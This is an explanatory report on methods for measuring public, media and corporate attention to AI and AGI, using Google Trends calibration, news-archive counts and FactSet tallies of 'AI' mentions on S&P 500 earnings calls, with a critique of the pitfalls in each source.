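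West tested the method on 200 Bavarian towns. In an ordinary Google Trends chart with Munich and three other towns, the small town of Arnstorf scored 0 in every week of 2019. With the anchor bank, search interest in Munich was about 2% of that in "facebook" and interest in Arnstorf about 0.003%, and both towns had usable curves. Once the bank was built, measuring each town took only two requests on average.

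With "ChatGPT" as the reference, "AGI" might peak at 20 in a chart where a middle query peaks at 100, and the middle query might peak at 5 in a second chart where "ChatGPT" peaks at 100. The peak of "AGI" is then 20/100 × 5/100 = 0.01 of ChatGPT's, or about 1 on a scale where ChatGPT's peak is 100.

Google shows 5 for anything between 4.5 and 5.5. That alone puts the answer anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, an error of 10% either way. The 20 could be anything from 19.5 to 20.5, which widens the range to 0.88–1.13. West's rule in the third step would reject the second chart, because a peak of 5 is too low, and would look for a better route. The choice of route makes a large difference:

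| Route from "AGI" to "ChatGPT" | Estimate | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, "AGI" peaks at 1 | 1 | 0.5–1.5 |
| One middle query, with peaks of 20 and 5 | 1 | 0.88–1.13 |
| One middle query, with peaks of 10 and 10 | 1 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Four middle queries, with peaks of 40 in all five charts | 1.02 | 0.96–1.09 |

The last route is close to the best possible. West shows that rounding does the least harm when each anchor is about 37% (1/e) as popular as the next. His ranges cover only rounding error, but every extra chart adds sampling noise, so a long chain is less precise than its range indicates unless the researcher repeats the downloads.

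An anchor bank can't recover searches that Google withholds. In *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?*, Horta Ribeiro, Zannettou and colleagues (2021) tried to build banks for dozens of countries but dropped four, including South Korea, because the data were too noisy. In the remaining 72 countries, about 8% of their requests returned no data.

Calibration also doesn't show which meaning of a word people had in mind when they searched for it. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applied West's tool to the vocabulary of language models and reports heavy contamination for "Attention", which names a mechanism inside these models but is also an everyday word. "Large Language Model" gave a cleaner curve, which rose from late 2021. Because that is so close to the break in January 2022, some of the rise may come from Google's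 new sample.

### From Taylor Swift to birds

*How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts and published twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release, is the best-known attempt to show the scale of AI searches. It compared search interest in four subjects with search interest in familiar ones. One of the four was AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

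| Searches for | Where | Earlier level | Level by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | Not yet released | Above Taylor Swift; about a third of the word game Wordle |
| OpenAI | United States | Usually below Blockbuster Video, a defunct rental chain | Similar to Samsung, after a rise of about 15 times |
| AI | World | Similar to dinosaurs | Similar to birds, after roughly tripling in under a year |
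| AI alignment | World | Similar to "digital scent technology" | Similar to colonization of the moon, or higher |

These comparisons are more informative than a bare index, but search interest in the familiar subjects also changes. Wordle had by then fallen to about a third of its spring 2022 level, so ChatGPT would have scored about a ninth against Wordle at its height. Stewart acknowledged reading the graphs by eye, without statistical tests. The ChatGPT comparison uses exact search terms, while the other three use topics. Searches about alignment seemed to have quadrupled in two years, but Google's sample changed during that period, so the true growth may be smaller. The jumps for ChatGPT and OpenAI came after that change and are much too large to be sampling noise.

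Stewart didn't chart AGI, and nearly four years later nobody seems to have published a documented series of searches for "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence" that runs from before ChatGPT to 2026.

The available figures come instead from companies that sell trend data. Exploding Topics' *Artificial general intelligence* lists a volume of 13.6 million and growth of 700% for the phrase, but doesn't explain how the company calculated either. Its *Ai superintelligence* lists a volume of 2,900 and growth of 3,233%. When a different period is selected, the volume is the same but the growth is more than 99 times. The starting volume was probably close to zero, in which case the growth rate can be almost any number. None of these figures is fit to cite as evidence that interest in AGI rose.

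Researchers who document their search data have mostly measured interest in AI rather than AGI. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of how AI innovation and public response affect each other, built an index from US searches for 20 terms between 2014 and 2023. The terms include "deepfake", "robotics" and "ChatGPT", but neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". The study collected each term separately, so each peaks at 100 on its own scale, and the raw figures can't show whether people searched more for "ChatGPT" or "AI surveillance". In *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States*, Canback (2026) compared search interest in AI with interest in YouTube, Taylor Swift and several sports, and concluded that AI had captured the nation's attention. That may well be right, but it doesn't show whether interest in AGI also grew.

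Google's lists of the fastest-growing searches are only weak evidence of interest in AGI. Search Engine Land reports the global top ten for 2025, which includes two AI products, Gemini in first place and DeepSeek in sixth. AGI's absence proves little, because a list of ten leaves out almost every query.

### Curiosity, homework and finding the website

Many searches for "ChatGPT" come from people who type the name into the browser's address bar and click the first result to open it. West notes that the names of popular websites dominate search in general, which is why he could use "facebook" as his reference. Google filters out repeated searches only when they come within a short time, so someone who opens ChatGPT this way every morning can add to the index every day. If that person installed the app, those searches would stop even if they used ChatGPT more than before.

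"AGI" has no comparable website for people to look for. A chart of the two terms therefore compares use of a product with curiosity about an idea, and a weekly ratio can rise just because more people have installed the app. West's method avoids that particular error because it divides by a single number, the reference query's peak over the whole period.

Other searches come from students. *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026), a study of how people look for information about physics, plotted American searches for the topic ChatGPT over the 2024–25 academic year. Within Google's Science category, these searches followed the academic calendar, as searches for kinetic energy did. The category filter probably selects for students, so this doesn't show what share of all ChatGPT searches are for homework. If teachers set essays on AGI, searches for AGI could also rise each September and fall over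 the winter break. Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier removes most of this effect and most of the tax-season effect.

Searches that contain "AI" are often about choosing a tool. On a Google Trends page about AI searches, the most common endings for "best AI for" are coding, writing and math, followed by image generation and writing essays. Someone who wants help with an essay may have no view on AGI. For searches that contain "AGI", the related queries listed below the chart are the best clue to what people meant. If "adjusted gross income" is near the top, the series is measuring interest in taxes.

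### Questions that now go to chatbots

Google Trends does not count questions typed into ChatGPT. Someone wondering what AGI meant would probably have asked Google in 2022, but by 2026 many people would ask a chatbot. Google launched its own chatbot-like search, AI Mode, in the United States in May 2025. According to Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.*, AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users, and the number of queries more than doubled every quarter in its first year. Google says that Trends data from AI Mode are not available on the public site.

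The shift from Google to chatbots almost certainly distorts the data for recent years, and for a subject like AGI it probably makes the index too low. Suppose 1,000 people a week looked up AGI in 2023, all on Google. In 2026 the number is 1,500, but 40% of them ask a chatbot, which leaves 900 on Google. If Google's total search volume hasn't changed, the index falls by 10% even though interest has risen by 50%. If the total has grown by 20%, the index falls by 25%.

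Google reports that its queries are at an all-time high and says its AI features are the main reason. This is evidence against the idea that people are abandoning Google, though the company has an interest in reporting growth. People may still be taking questions to chatbots while using ordinary search to find websites and shops. The public Google Trends site divides searches for a term by total searches, but Google doesn't say whether that total includes AI Mode queries. If it does, the index for "AGI" falls further as AI Mode grows.

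Nobody has published an estimate of how much the move from search to chatbots has reduced searches for AGI. A rough check is to chart searches for other ideas that people look up out of curiosity and that had no big news of their own, such as "string theory" or "game theory". If searches for "AGI" and these terms all fell by 30% between two years, the move to chatbots is a better explanation than a loss of interest in AGI. The check probably corrects too little, since people who are curious about AGI are likely to have taken up chatbots earlier than most. Wikipedia page views, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest as an alternative to search data, are worth adding because they give absolute numbers, but chatbots can also answer questions that used to send people to Wikipedia.

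A rise in searches for "AGI" after 2023 is therefore stronger evidence than a fall of the same size, because it happened despite this drain.

### A procedure that someone else can repeat

The aim is that a second person, starting from the written instructions, gets the same curve to within the stated error.

1. Write down the queries, country, period, category and search type before opening a chart. A reasonable choice is the United States, web search, all categories, from January 2022 to the last complete month. Use the quoted phrase "artificial general intelligence", the matching topic if Google offers one, and "AGI" as a search term with "tax", "income" and "IRS" excluded.
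2. Treat "superintelligence" separately, and end its American series on 18 September 2026, the day before Trump's renaming campaign began. Cawley reported that the rest of the world was ignoring the new name, so a British or Indian series may stay usable for longer.
3. Download the whole period in one request. Never join two downloads from the website, and drop the current week or month, for which Google shows partial data.
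4. Repeat the download on ten different days, because repeats on the same day return the same sample. Average the results for each week and report how much they vary. If a week's values have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the average is 8/√10, or about 2.5 points.
5. Record zeros as "too low to report", and leave out any query with zeros in more than a few weeks. Monthly figures, or several spellings joined with plus signs, may lift a rare query above the threshold.
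6. Put the queries on a common scale with West's published code, or by hand with every peak at 10 or above. Use a dull reference, such as a common food, as well as "ChatGPT". Give the range from rounding next to each estimate.
7. Chart three or four unrelated queries with the same settings. If "bread" and "birds" jump in the same week as "AGI", the cause is probably in Google's data.
8. Save the related queries for each year, and read them for signs of taxes, coursework or product names.
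9. Compare each month with the same month in other years, and run the check with "string theory" before reporting any decline after 2023.
10. Publish the raw files with the date of each download, the exact queries, any topic identifiers and the code.

Djorno and colleagues also remove long-term trends from their data, which helped them forecast hospital admissions for flu. Someone measuring the spread of AGI talk should skip that step, because the long-term trend is what they are trying to measure.

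## Counting articles in news archives

Researchers can read the articles behind a news count, but not the searches behind a Google Trends index. However, the count depends on which outlets the archive holds, and those change from year to year. Most published studies search for "AI" or "ChatGPT" rather than "AGI", so they reveal less about AGI talk than their size suggests.

### What each archive holds

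Media Cloud is a free archive of online news run by academic and non-profit researchers. It draws on more than 60,000 sources and has collections for over 100 countries. Anyone can search the text, but copyright prevents the project from releasing it, so researchers have to download a list of web addresses and open each article themselves. *Media Cloud 2.0*, by Leon, McGrady and colleagues, describes a rebuilt system with more than 1.8 billion stories, for which the team reprocessed all the older material. Counts from the old and new systems may not match, so recounting the whole period is safer than extending an old series.

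The GDELT Project monitors online news in many languages and also searches television news captions. The NOW (News on the Web) corpus gives a mention rate, the number of times a word occurs per million words, rather than the share of documents that contain it. ProQuest and LexisNexis sell access to newspaper text, mostly to libraries and companies.

| Archive | Contents | Changes in its outlets | Copies and paywalls |
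|---|---|---|---|
| Media Cloud | Online news | Sources join at different dates | Each site's copy of an agency story counts; a paywall can hide part of an article |
| GDELT | Online news; captions of television news | The list of sites keeps changing | As for Media Cloud |
| NOW corpus | Online newspapers and magazines in English | Grows daily, with a changing mix of sites | Users mostly see short extracts, so copies are hard to spot |
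| ProQuest | Newspapers, magazines and press-release wires | Depends on publishers' licences and the library's subscription | Includes many paywalled papers; print and web versions of one article can both appear |
| A newspaper's own archive | Nearly everything the paper published | One outlet, though its output changes | Full text, including any agency stories the paper ran |

Changes in the set of outlets can be the most misleading, because they can look exactly like a trend. Media Cloud has data for a source only from the date it began collecting that source's feed. Suppose the general newspapers in an archive publish 100,000 articles a year, 200 (0.2%) of which mention AGI. The next year the archive adds some technology sites with 10,000 articles, 300 of which mention AGI. The newspapers write about AGI exactly as often as before, but the share for the whole archive rises to 500 in 110,000,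 or 0.45%. Counting only the outlets that the archive covered for the whole period avoids this problem.

Paywalls cause a less obvious error because Media Cloud and GDELT work from the page a website delivers, which for a paywalled paper may be only the opening paragraphs. They then miss any mention of AGI later in the article, and when a paper tightens its paywall, its coverage of AGI appears to fall.

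### How far coverage rose after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage from the six months after. They started from a ranking of the world's 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. They had a commercial service search Google, rather than a news archive, for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning" on the remaining 18 sites. The service collected 15,539 pages.

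Ryazanov and colleagues discarded most of those pages: 4,827 duplicates or near-duplicates, 132 pages in other languages, and 4,525 that had "AI" in the page's code but not in the article. That left 6,055 articles, of which 5,846 mentioned AI and the rest only ChatGPT. Reporting the raw number of hits would have overstated the coverage by a factor of about 2.5.

The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a 6.4-fold increase. Ryazanov and colleagues write in their abstract that media attention "rose tenfold", but in the body of the paper they put the increase at more than six times, and they don't explain the difference. The only rise of about tenfold in their results is at each of the five Indian sites. Averaging the growth of individual sites would also give a much higher figure than 6.4, because only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, which implies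 a rise of roughly a hundred times at that site. The 6.4 figure is the better one to cite, though it may be a little high, because Ryazanov and colleagues mention signs that Google favours recent pages, which would make the earlier months look emptier than they were.

Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* used Media Cloud for online news and GDELT for television, and found that online coverage only picked up properly in January and February 2023. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021*, the number of articles peaked on 7 and 8 February, when Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine Bing, just after Google unveiled its own, Bard. For the next few months, coverage stayed at more than twice its late-January level. At that level, ChatGPT received about as much coverage as Bitcoin did in 2021, and far less than cryptocurrency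 did after the exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022.

In *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, Xian, Li and colleagues used a larger collection from ProQuest, with 24,827 articles published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. They searched for "large language model", "LLM", "ChatGPT" and the names of other models, including Google's PaLM, which also matched articles about palms. After reading 100 articles and finding many irrelevant ones, they counted a model's name as a match only if the article also named the company behind it. An earlier version of the paper, *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), described the same 24,827 articles as coverage of generative AI, a broader label than the search terms support.

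Coverage of companies' new products in this collection jumped in the weeks that Xian and colleagues date 12 and 19 February 2023, and coverage of regulation and security jumped in the week they date 7 May. They link these jumps to announcements by Google and Microsoft on 6 and 7 February and to a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May. All three weekly dates are Sundays. If they mark the ends of weeks, as they do in some common software, the first and third jumps fall in the same weeks as the events, but if they mark the beginnings, the coverage came several days after the events. Anyone who publishes weekly counts should state whether the dates mark the start or end of each week.

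About 12% of the collection consists of company press releases rather than journalism. The distributors PR Newswire and Business Wire account for 3,076 articles, while *The New York Times* has 128. This imbalance arose partly because the researchers' university had no full-text access to ProQuest's database of major American dailies, so they had to find those papers' articles in other ProQuest databases. The count could rise because more companies were announcing chatbots, even if editors were no more interested in the subject.

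Other archives also show that coverage of AI rose, but not that it stayed high everywhere. An analysis of the NOW corpus by the company Everypixel, summarized by MarketingProfs, found that use of "AI" grew steadily from 2016 through most of 2022 and then surged through 2023. However, The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reported in April 2024 that mentions of OpenAI had largely disappeared from television. A study that ends six months after ChatGPT came out can't show whether the new level of coverage lasted.

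### How much of it mentioned AGI

Ryazanov and colleagues also counted articles that mention AGI in some form. They found 15 in the six months before ChatGPT and 100 in the six months after. In each period, these made up about 1.9% of the articles on AI in the data, which the researchers found somewhat unexpected.

Two ratios help to interpret these numbers:

AGI articles ÷ all articles = (AGI articles ÷ AI articles) × (AI articles ÷ all articles)

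Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the number of articles mentioning AGI on the 18 sites grew by a factor of 6.7. The number of AI articles grew by a factor of 6.4, while the share of them that mentioned AGI grew by a factor of only about 1.05. Almost all of the growth in AGI coverage therefore came from the growth in AI coverage.

That conclusion is based on 15 articles. Allowing for chance, the true change in AGI's share of AI coverage could be anything from a 40% fall to an 80% rise. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that the count omits articles that mention AGI but never use "AI" on its own. They also did not record how many articles the sites published in total, so the last ratio in the formula is unknown.

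The only other published series seems to be a chart in Kaiser's *"AI" discourse as misinformation*. The chart tracks the terms "AI", "generative AI" and "AGI" in Media Cloud's collection of national American outlets from November 2020 to November 2023. Journalists mostly wrote plain "AI", though Kaiser doesn't give the counts. Kaiser argues that the plain term makes readers think of humanlike machines from films, even in an article about a chatbot. If so, a count of "AGI" misses some of the articles that make readers think of such machines.

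No documented count of "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence" in the news appears to cover the years since 2023. The newer collections have other subjects. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examines 20,581 headlines about AI from August 2024 to July 2025, and *GenAI Governance Framing in Online News (GDELT 2.0, 2022–2026)* is about the regulation of generative AI. Executives began to avoid "AGI" in 2025, but nobody has shown whether newspapers did the same.

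Searching the existing collections again would not fill the gap, because of how researchers built them. An exact search for "artificial intelligence" misses articles that use only "artificial general intelligence", because "general" splits the phrase. The 40 search terms in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of 12,385 articles from 105 news sites, include "General Artificial Intelligence", a word order few people use, but not "AGI". They also include "Virtual Reality" and "Weapons System". Anthis and colleagues searched for newspaper articles with even broader terms, such as "big data" and "bot", and found 530,445. They then filtered out short, non-English and badly scanned texts, setting the filters to remove about 30%, which left 371,312. This filtering is reasonable for a study of how people talk about AI, but it would distort a count over time if scan quality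 had changed.

### How to make the missing count

Media Cloud is the best starting point for American news because anyone can repeat the count for free. The researcher takes a list of outlets, checks how many articles Media Cloud holds for each one in every month since January 2022, and drops any outlet that starts late or has a gap, including those founded after ChatGPT's release. The newer outlets could form a second series, but adding them to the first would recreate the problem with the technology sites.

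For each outlet, the researcher needs only three monthly counts: all articles, articles that mention AI, and articles that mention AGI or superintelligence. The third count has to be corrected for false hits and missed articles, using the hand-coded samples described earlier. If an archive doesn't show its total number of articles, a search for the word "the" gives a close estimate. The main result should be AGI articles as a share of all articles, alongside their share of AI articles. Reporting the share at the median outlet also helps, because one prolific site can dominate a pooled total.

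Because archives can hold several copies of the same story, researchers need two counts. Counting every copy comes closer to measuring what readers could have seen, while counting each story once comes closer to measuring how often journalists chose to write about AGI. To find copies, a program can break each article into overlapping runs of five words, then divide the number of runs two articles share by the number of different runs in the two combined. For example, a 600-word agency story has 596 runs. If a local paper cuts the last 60 words, its version has 536 runs, all of which are in the original, so the score is 536/596, or 0.90. A threshold of 0.8 would treat the two as one story. If researchers remove copies from the count of AGI articles but not from the total number of articles, the share of articles mentioning AGI will be too low.

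Press-release wires should stay out of the panel, and the two-word "super intelligence" needs its own column from September 2026.

Monthly figures may be too noisy to interpret. If a panel publishes 50 articles a month that mention AGI, the standard error is about √50, or 7 articles (14%). For a quarter with 150 such articles, it is about 8%. The real uncertainty is larger, since articles cluster after events.

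Raw totals from a single search are much less useful. A University of Nottingham blog post reports that a Nexis search on 8 June 2023 for 'existential risk' AND AI OR 'artificial intelligence' returned more than 2,000 articles. Without the total number of articles in the same papers, readers can't tell whether 2,000 is a lot. The search is also hard to repeat in other databases. Nexis applies OR before AND, so the search matched articles containing "existential risk" and either name for AI. A database that applies AND first would return every article containing "artificial intelligence".

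### Who speaks and which dangers they name

Ryazanov and colleagues also studied how the language of the articles changed. They used a program to label the situations, such as someone making a statement or issuing a warning, in the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. Statements grew from 2.5% of all labels before ChatGPT to 3.5% after, and references to leaders, mostly executives and politicians, grew from 0.6% to 1.1%. The researchers didn't record who made each statement, but they conclude that business leaders and governments had gained a larger role in the discussion.

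The number of news articles containing AGI forecasts can exceed the number of people making those forecasts. If a hundred newspapers report one executive's prediction of AGI by 2030, the count would include a hundred articles that all reflect one person's belief. An earlier study by Brennen and colleagues, which Ryazanov and colleagues cite, found that ten AI scholars received 70% of the space that American and British media gave to such experts.

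The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that rise may only reflect more discussion of AI within each article, since the average article mentioned AI about a third more often, which gave more chances for a danger to appear. But danger also grew as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and warnings roughly tripled.

Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from before ChatGPT and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. In many of the rest, AI was neutral or helped against some other danger. The increase came largely from sentences about specific harms, such as fraud, convincing scam emails and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about vague threats from AI in general roughly doubled,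 to nearly a third.

Little of this is about AGI. An article on exam cheating raises the measure of danger but has nothing to do with machines that match people at most tasks. Fears of catastrophe also grew. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* describes a count of newspaper articles that contain the word "apocalypse". 2023 was the first year in which more of these articles touched on AI than on nuclear concerns.

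### Tone and talk of the future

*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna (Paluch, 2026), analyzed 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Paluch found them by searching ProQuest for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". A program scored each article's emotional tone from its vocabulary. A second score compared hopeful words about the future with fearful ones.

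Tone became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year, while talk of the future became more hopeful by 0.026 a year. The total changes over seven years were small, at about 0.22 and 0.18 standard deviations. An article with the average tone of late 2024 would have been at roughly the 41st percentile at the start of 2018. Centrist outlets accounted for most of the rise in hopeful language about the future.

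Paluch had expected ChatGPT's release to change these trends, but found no significant overall break in either. However, tone became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and more negative in right-leaning ones. The short comparison period weakens the evidence for no overall break. Paluch compared only the 30 days before the release with the 30 days after, and the Columbia Journalism Review analysis shows that online coverage took off in the two months after that period ended in late December 2022. Paluch also points out that searching for the exact phrase misses articles that say only "ChatGPT" or "generative AI". These articles became more common just when a change was most likely.

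The results are compatible with the increase in danger that Ryazanov and colleagues found, because the studies measured different things. Ryazanov and colleagues measured what the sentences about AI describe, while Paluch scored the vocabulary of whole articles, which can include a warning about fraud among cheerful paragraphs about productivity. Xian and colleagues, using a model trained on Twitter messages, classified 66% of their articles as neutral and 28% as positive. Local and specialized American outlets, a group that includes the press-release wires, were the most positive.

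None of these scores measures belief about when AGI will arrive. A word such as "threat" counts as fearful even in a sentence that dismisses the threat, and an article can be hopeful about AI in medicine without taking a view on AGI.

### A project that failed

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, tried to measure how much of the European press was writing about AGI. The project aimed to separate articles about AI's existing capabilities and their risks from articles about the futuristic risks of AGI. Kayser-Bril (2024) explains in *How Not to* why the results were unusable.

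The team paid for LexisNexis and spent hours downloading articles from 2013 to 2023 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "algorithm". The files mixed each article's text with its date and other details, so a program could not easily separate the text from the rest. Some articles were unrelated to the search, and many appeared more than once. The team narrowed the collection to nine outlets in English, Spanish and French, which still left over 30,000 articles.

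They labelled 150 articles by hand and asked ChatGPT 3.5 to sort the rest. The two categories proved too few, so the team added four more, for the AI industry, regulation, work, and language that treats machines as human. ChatGPT then made more mistakes on the original two. If each article had one label, the 150 articles would average 25 per category, and a measured accuracy of 90% in a category of that size would have a standard error of six percentage points.

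The team also struggled to classify some articles that described how AI might end humanity and then explained that this was unlikely. Even after refining the definitions, they weren't sure the categories were clear enough. Kayser-Bril doesn't put most of the blame on the language model, and suggests that counting words, or splitting articles into passages of a few sentences, might have been enough.

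Models are much better now, and one from 2026 would probably sort those articles far more accurately. A person would still have to decide whether an article that raises the prospect of AGI to reject it counts as an article about AGI. The team could have found that problem by reading 50 articles before paying for the archive.

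## Counting AI mentions in earnings calls

Transcripts of earnings calls are easier to count than news articles because the set of texts changes little between quarters. Almost every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, holds one call a quarter, and data companies sell the transcripts. But the published counts cover mentions of "AI", so they are not direct evidence about talk of AGI.

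### Who said the word

In an earnings call, managers first read out prepared remarks and then take questions from analysts, most of whom work for banks and investment firms. A search of the whole transcript counts the call as mentioning AI even if only an analyst brought it up.

After ChatGPT, AI spread faster in analysts' questions than in managers' prepared remarks. Pai counted the two separately in *Twice as Many Companies Get AI Questions From Analysts*, which covers more than 4,000 companies listed in the United States. The number of companies whose managers discussed AI in prepared remarks rose from 499 in 2019 to 1,161 in 2023, a factor of 2.3. The number that analysts asked about AI rose from 111 to 597, a factor of 5.4, and almost all of that increase came after 2022, when the number was 133. Managers still brought up AI at about twice as many companies as analysts did in 2023. Pai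 is the chief technology officer of Hudson Labs, which sells this kind of data. The search also covered machine learning and related terms, so these totals aren't comparable with counts of "AI" alone.

A prepared remark about AI may have little to do with the company's business. Pai quotes the chief executive of Jianpu Technology, a Chinese financial company, who told investors in 2023 that an AI-generated voice would deliver the next part of the presentation.

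The other counts in this section combine managers' remarks with analysts' questions. Transcripts label each speaker, so a researcher with the full text can separate the two. The share of calls on which a manager says "AI" before any analyst does is a better measure of what companies want to talk about than the combined counts.

### FactSet's series for the S&P 500

The financial data company FactSet publishes the most regular public series. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing "AI" on Q1 Earnings Calls* (Butters, 2023) found that 110 companies used the term. Butters, a senior analyst at FactSet, has repeated the search nearly every quarter since. The newest count, in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"* (Butters, 2026), is 337.

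The table groups calls by the quarter whose results managers were presenting. Most calls about the first quarter take place in April and May. The last column gives the share of information technology companies whose calls included "AI".

| Results for | First count | Month of post | Latest revision | Technology sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | Not available | | 78 | |
| Q1 2023 | 110 | May 2023 | 117 | 66% |
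| Q2 2023 | 177 | September 2023 | 182 | 88% |
| Q3 2023 | 152 | December 2023 | | 79% |
| Q4 2023 | 179 | March 2024 | | 85% |
| Q1 2024 | 199 | May 2024 | 214 | 91% |
| Q2 2024 | 210 | September 2024 | 212 | 91% |
| Q3 2024 | Not available | | 212 | |
| Q4 2024 | 241 | March 2025 | 247 | 93% |
| Q1 2025 | 210 | June 2025 | 218 | 94% |
| Q2 2025 | 287 | September 2025 | 292 | 98% |
| Q3 2025 | 306 | December 2025 | 314 | 95% |
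| Q4 2025 | 331 | March 2026 | 334 | 94% |
| Q1 2026 | 337 | June 2026 | | 97% |

FactSet does not appear to have published a count for the second or third quarter of 2026.

FactSet's search for fourth-quarter results normally starts on 15 December, which in 2022 was two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the 78 calls counted for that quarter aren't a baseline from before ChatGPT. The five-year average of 57 that Butters gave in May 2023 allows a rough estimate of the earlier level. If it covers the 20 quarters up to and including the first quarter of 2023, the 18 quarters before ChatGPT averaged (20 × 57 − 110 − 78) ÷ 18, or about 53 calls. That means "AI" came up on roughly one call in ten before ChatGPT, compared with two in three by spring 2026.

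Butters also notes in every post that the new count is well above its five-year and ten-year averages. That is true of almost any series that has risen for several years, so the comparison adds little information about the latest quarter.

### Late calls and new index members

One reason Butters revises old figures is that the first count often comes out before every company has held its call. The count for the first quarter of 2024, which covered calls from 15 March to 23 May, was 199 companies. By September the figure for that quarter was 211. In *Fewer S&P 500 Companies Discussing "AI" on Earnings Calls For Q3* (2023), Butters warned that companies reporting later would probably raise the Q3 total.

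Late calls can't explain all the revisions. The search for the last quarter of 2024 ran until 14 March 2025, the day before the next quarter's search began, and found 241 companies. Butters later gave 243 and then 247 for the same quarter, probably because FactSet applies the current membership of the S&P 500 to past quarters. If the index dropped a brewer and added a maker of AI servers, FactSet would stop counting the brewer's old calls and start counting the server maker's. The total for 2024 could then rise by one in 2025 without any new calls for that period.

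Keeping the same set of companies over time is useful, but this method chooses them with hindsight. Companies join the index after they have grown, and some recent members grew because of AI. They probably talked about AI earlier than the companies they replaced, which would make the revised 2023 figures too high for the S&P 500 as it was then. Some current members were not yet listed in the earliest years and held no earnings calls, which lowers the oldest figures.

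The size of a rise can depend on which version of the counts we use. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, the rise was 37% using first counts (210 to 287), 34% using the latest revisions (218 to 292), and 32% in Butters's own comparison of a revised count for the first quarter with a first count for the second (218 to 287). The revised figures are the best choice because both cover finished earnings seasons. When the change is small, even its direction can depend on the version. Between the first two quarters of 2024, first counts rose from 199 to 210, while the latest revisions fell from 214 to 212.

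The number of calls mentioning "AI" can also reach a record just because there are more calls to search. Butters counted 331 in March 2026, which was 68.2% of the 485 calls held by then, and 337 in June, which was 67.7% of 498.

### When calls become "mentions"

FactSet counts calls, but reporters sometimes describe its totals as mentions. In the *Fortune* newsletter *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade*, Estrada (2025) correctly gave 306 as the number of calls for the third quarter of 2025. For the same article, Butters counted the calls on which someone said "uncertainty" at least once, but Estrada reported the results as 415 "mentions" in the first quarter, 282 in the second and 201 in the third.

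The index has about 500 companies, so 415 calls mentioning uncertainty means that the word came up at more than four companies in five. The number of mentions must be at least 415 and is probably much higher, since people who bring up uncertainty on a call seldom say the word only once. Mistaking the 415 calls for 415 mentions would make uncertainty look like a minor subject, with less than one mention per call.

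Butters published both measures for the first quarter of 2024. The term "AI" came up on 199 calls, and speakers used it 11 times per call on average, for a total of about 2,200 mentions. Reporting the number of calls as the number of mentions would therefore understate mentions by a factor of about 11. Meta (95), Nvidia (86) and Microsoft (74) accounted for 255 of the mentions.

Half of the 199 companies had five mentions or fewer. Twelve had at least 50 each, and together they made up at least about a third of all mentions. A mention count for the S&P 500 therefore depends heavily on a dozen companies, most of which will talk about AI every quarter whatever happens elsewhere.

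The two measures can move differently. For the previous quarter, Butters counted 179 companies with an average of 13 mentions each, a total of about 2,300. The number of companies then rose by 11% while total mentions fell slightly. Total mentions may not really have fallen, because the later count missed calls held after 23 May. But the average did drop, and mentions on Nvidia's call fell from 114 to 86. AI talk was spreading to more companies but not becoming more frequent at the typical one, as the median stayed at 5 mentions.

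### Why the published counts don't join up

News agencies and consultants have published other counts of AI talk on earnings calls. Using them to fill gaps in FactSet's series would give wrong results, even when the counts cover the same companies.

Reuters searches S&P 500 transcripts from the data company LSEG for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". *'AI' stays front-and-center on quarterly conference calls* (2024) reports that the terms came up on 38% of calls held in January 2024, up from 34% at the same point in the previous season, with an average of 3.5 mentions per call. The two percentages are comparable because companies report in roughly the same order each quarter, but January's calls don't represent the whole season. Nvidia held its call on 21 February, so its 114 mentions were not in Reuters' average.

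Reuters' averages also look far lower than FactSet's because they include calls without any mention of AI. In *Companies double down on AI in June-quarter analyst calls*, Randewich (2023) reports that Reuters found 827 mentions on 76 of 221 calls. The average is 3.7 across all 221 calls, which is the figure Randewich reported, but 10.9 across the 76 calls that mentioned AI, which is close to FactSet's 11 and 13. Someone who compared Reuters' 3.7 with FactSet's 13 might conclude that AI talk had more than tripled within a few months.

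Insurance Journal's *AI Chatter Hits Record on European Earnings Calls Across Sectors* reports a Bloomberg count of 1,788 mentions of "AI" on calls about the last quarter of 2024 by companies in the Stoxx Europe 600 index, about a fifth more than a year earlier. The software company SAP had the most, with 81. Of the roughly 300 additional mentions, 30 came from the Finnish phone company Elisa, which went from 7 to 37. The total includes mentions by both executives and the analysts who questioned them. Calculating a share of calls would require knowing how many companies held one, and some European companies report only twice a year.

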